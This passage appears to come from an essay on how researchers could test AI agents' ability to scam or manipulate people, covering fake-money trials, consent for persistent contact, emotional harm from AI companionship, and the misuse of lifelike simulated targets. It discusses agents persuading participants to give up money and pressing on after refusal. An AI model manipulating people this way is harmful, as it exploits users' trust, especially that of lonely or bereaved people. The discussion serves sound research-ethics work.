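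Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as harmless apps and decoys for scammers, but none fully reproduces a real scam. A bonus of a few pounds is real money, but people may part with it more readily than with their savings. An employer's phishing test reaches people who haven't volunteered, but it has to stop at the click or the fake login page.

Researchers could test larger sums than studies have used so far without leaving anyone poorer. They could give participants £100 at the start, let an agent try to persuade them to hand it over, and return whatever they gave away. But participants would still know that the money had come from a study, and some would feel humiliated when they learned what had happened.

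Persistence is difficult to test because the test has to continue after someone says no, but research participants have the right to stop at any time. One solution is to ask for consent to repeated contact in advance and give participants a separate way to leave the study, such as a button that ends all messages. Participants could then say no to the app without withdrawing. But people who know they can end the pressure with a button may find it easier to bear than a scammer's victim would.

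Long friendships can also hurt people without any loss of money. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants became sadder about parting from what they knew was an AI. Someone who discovers that a friend never existed could be hurt more. An ethics board would have good reason to exclude recently bereaved or severely lonely people from such a trial, but they are among the people most at risk from a romance scam.

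Better tests can be misused. Moore and colleagues warn that a lifelike simulated target could help someone train a program to manipulate people more effectively, since the program could practise on the target millions of times. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing their methods and results while restricting access to the most accurate simulators, but fewer outsiders could then check whether the simulators behave like people.
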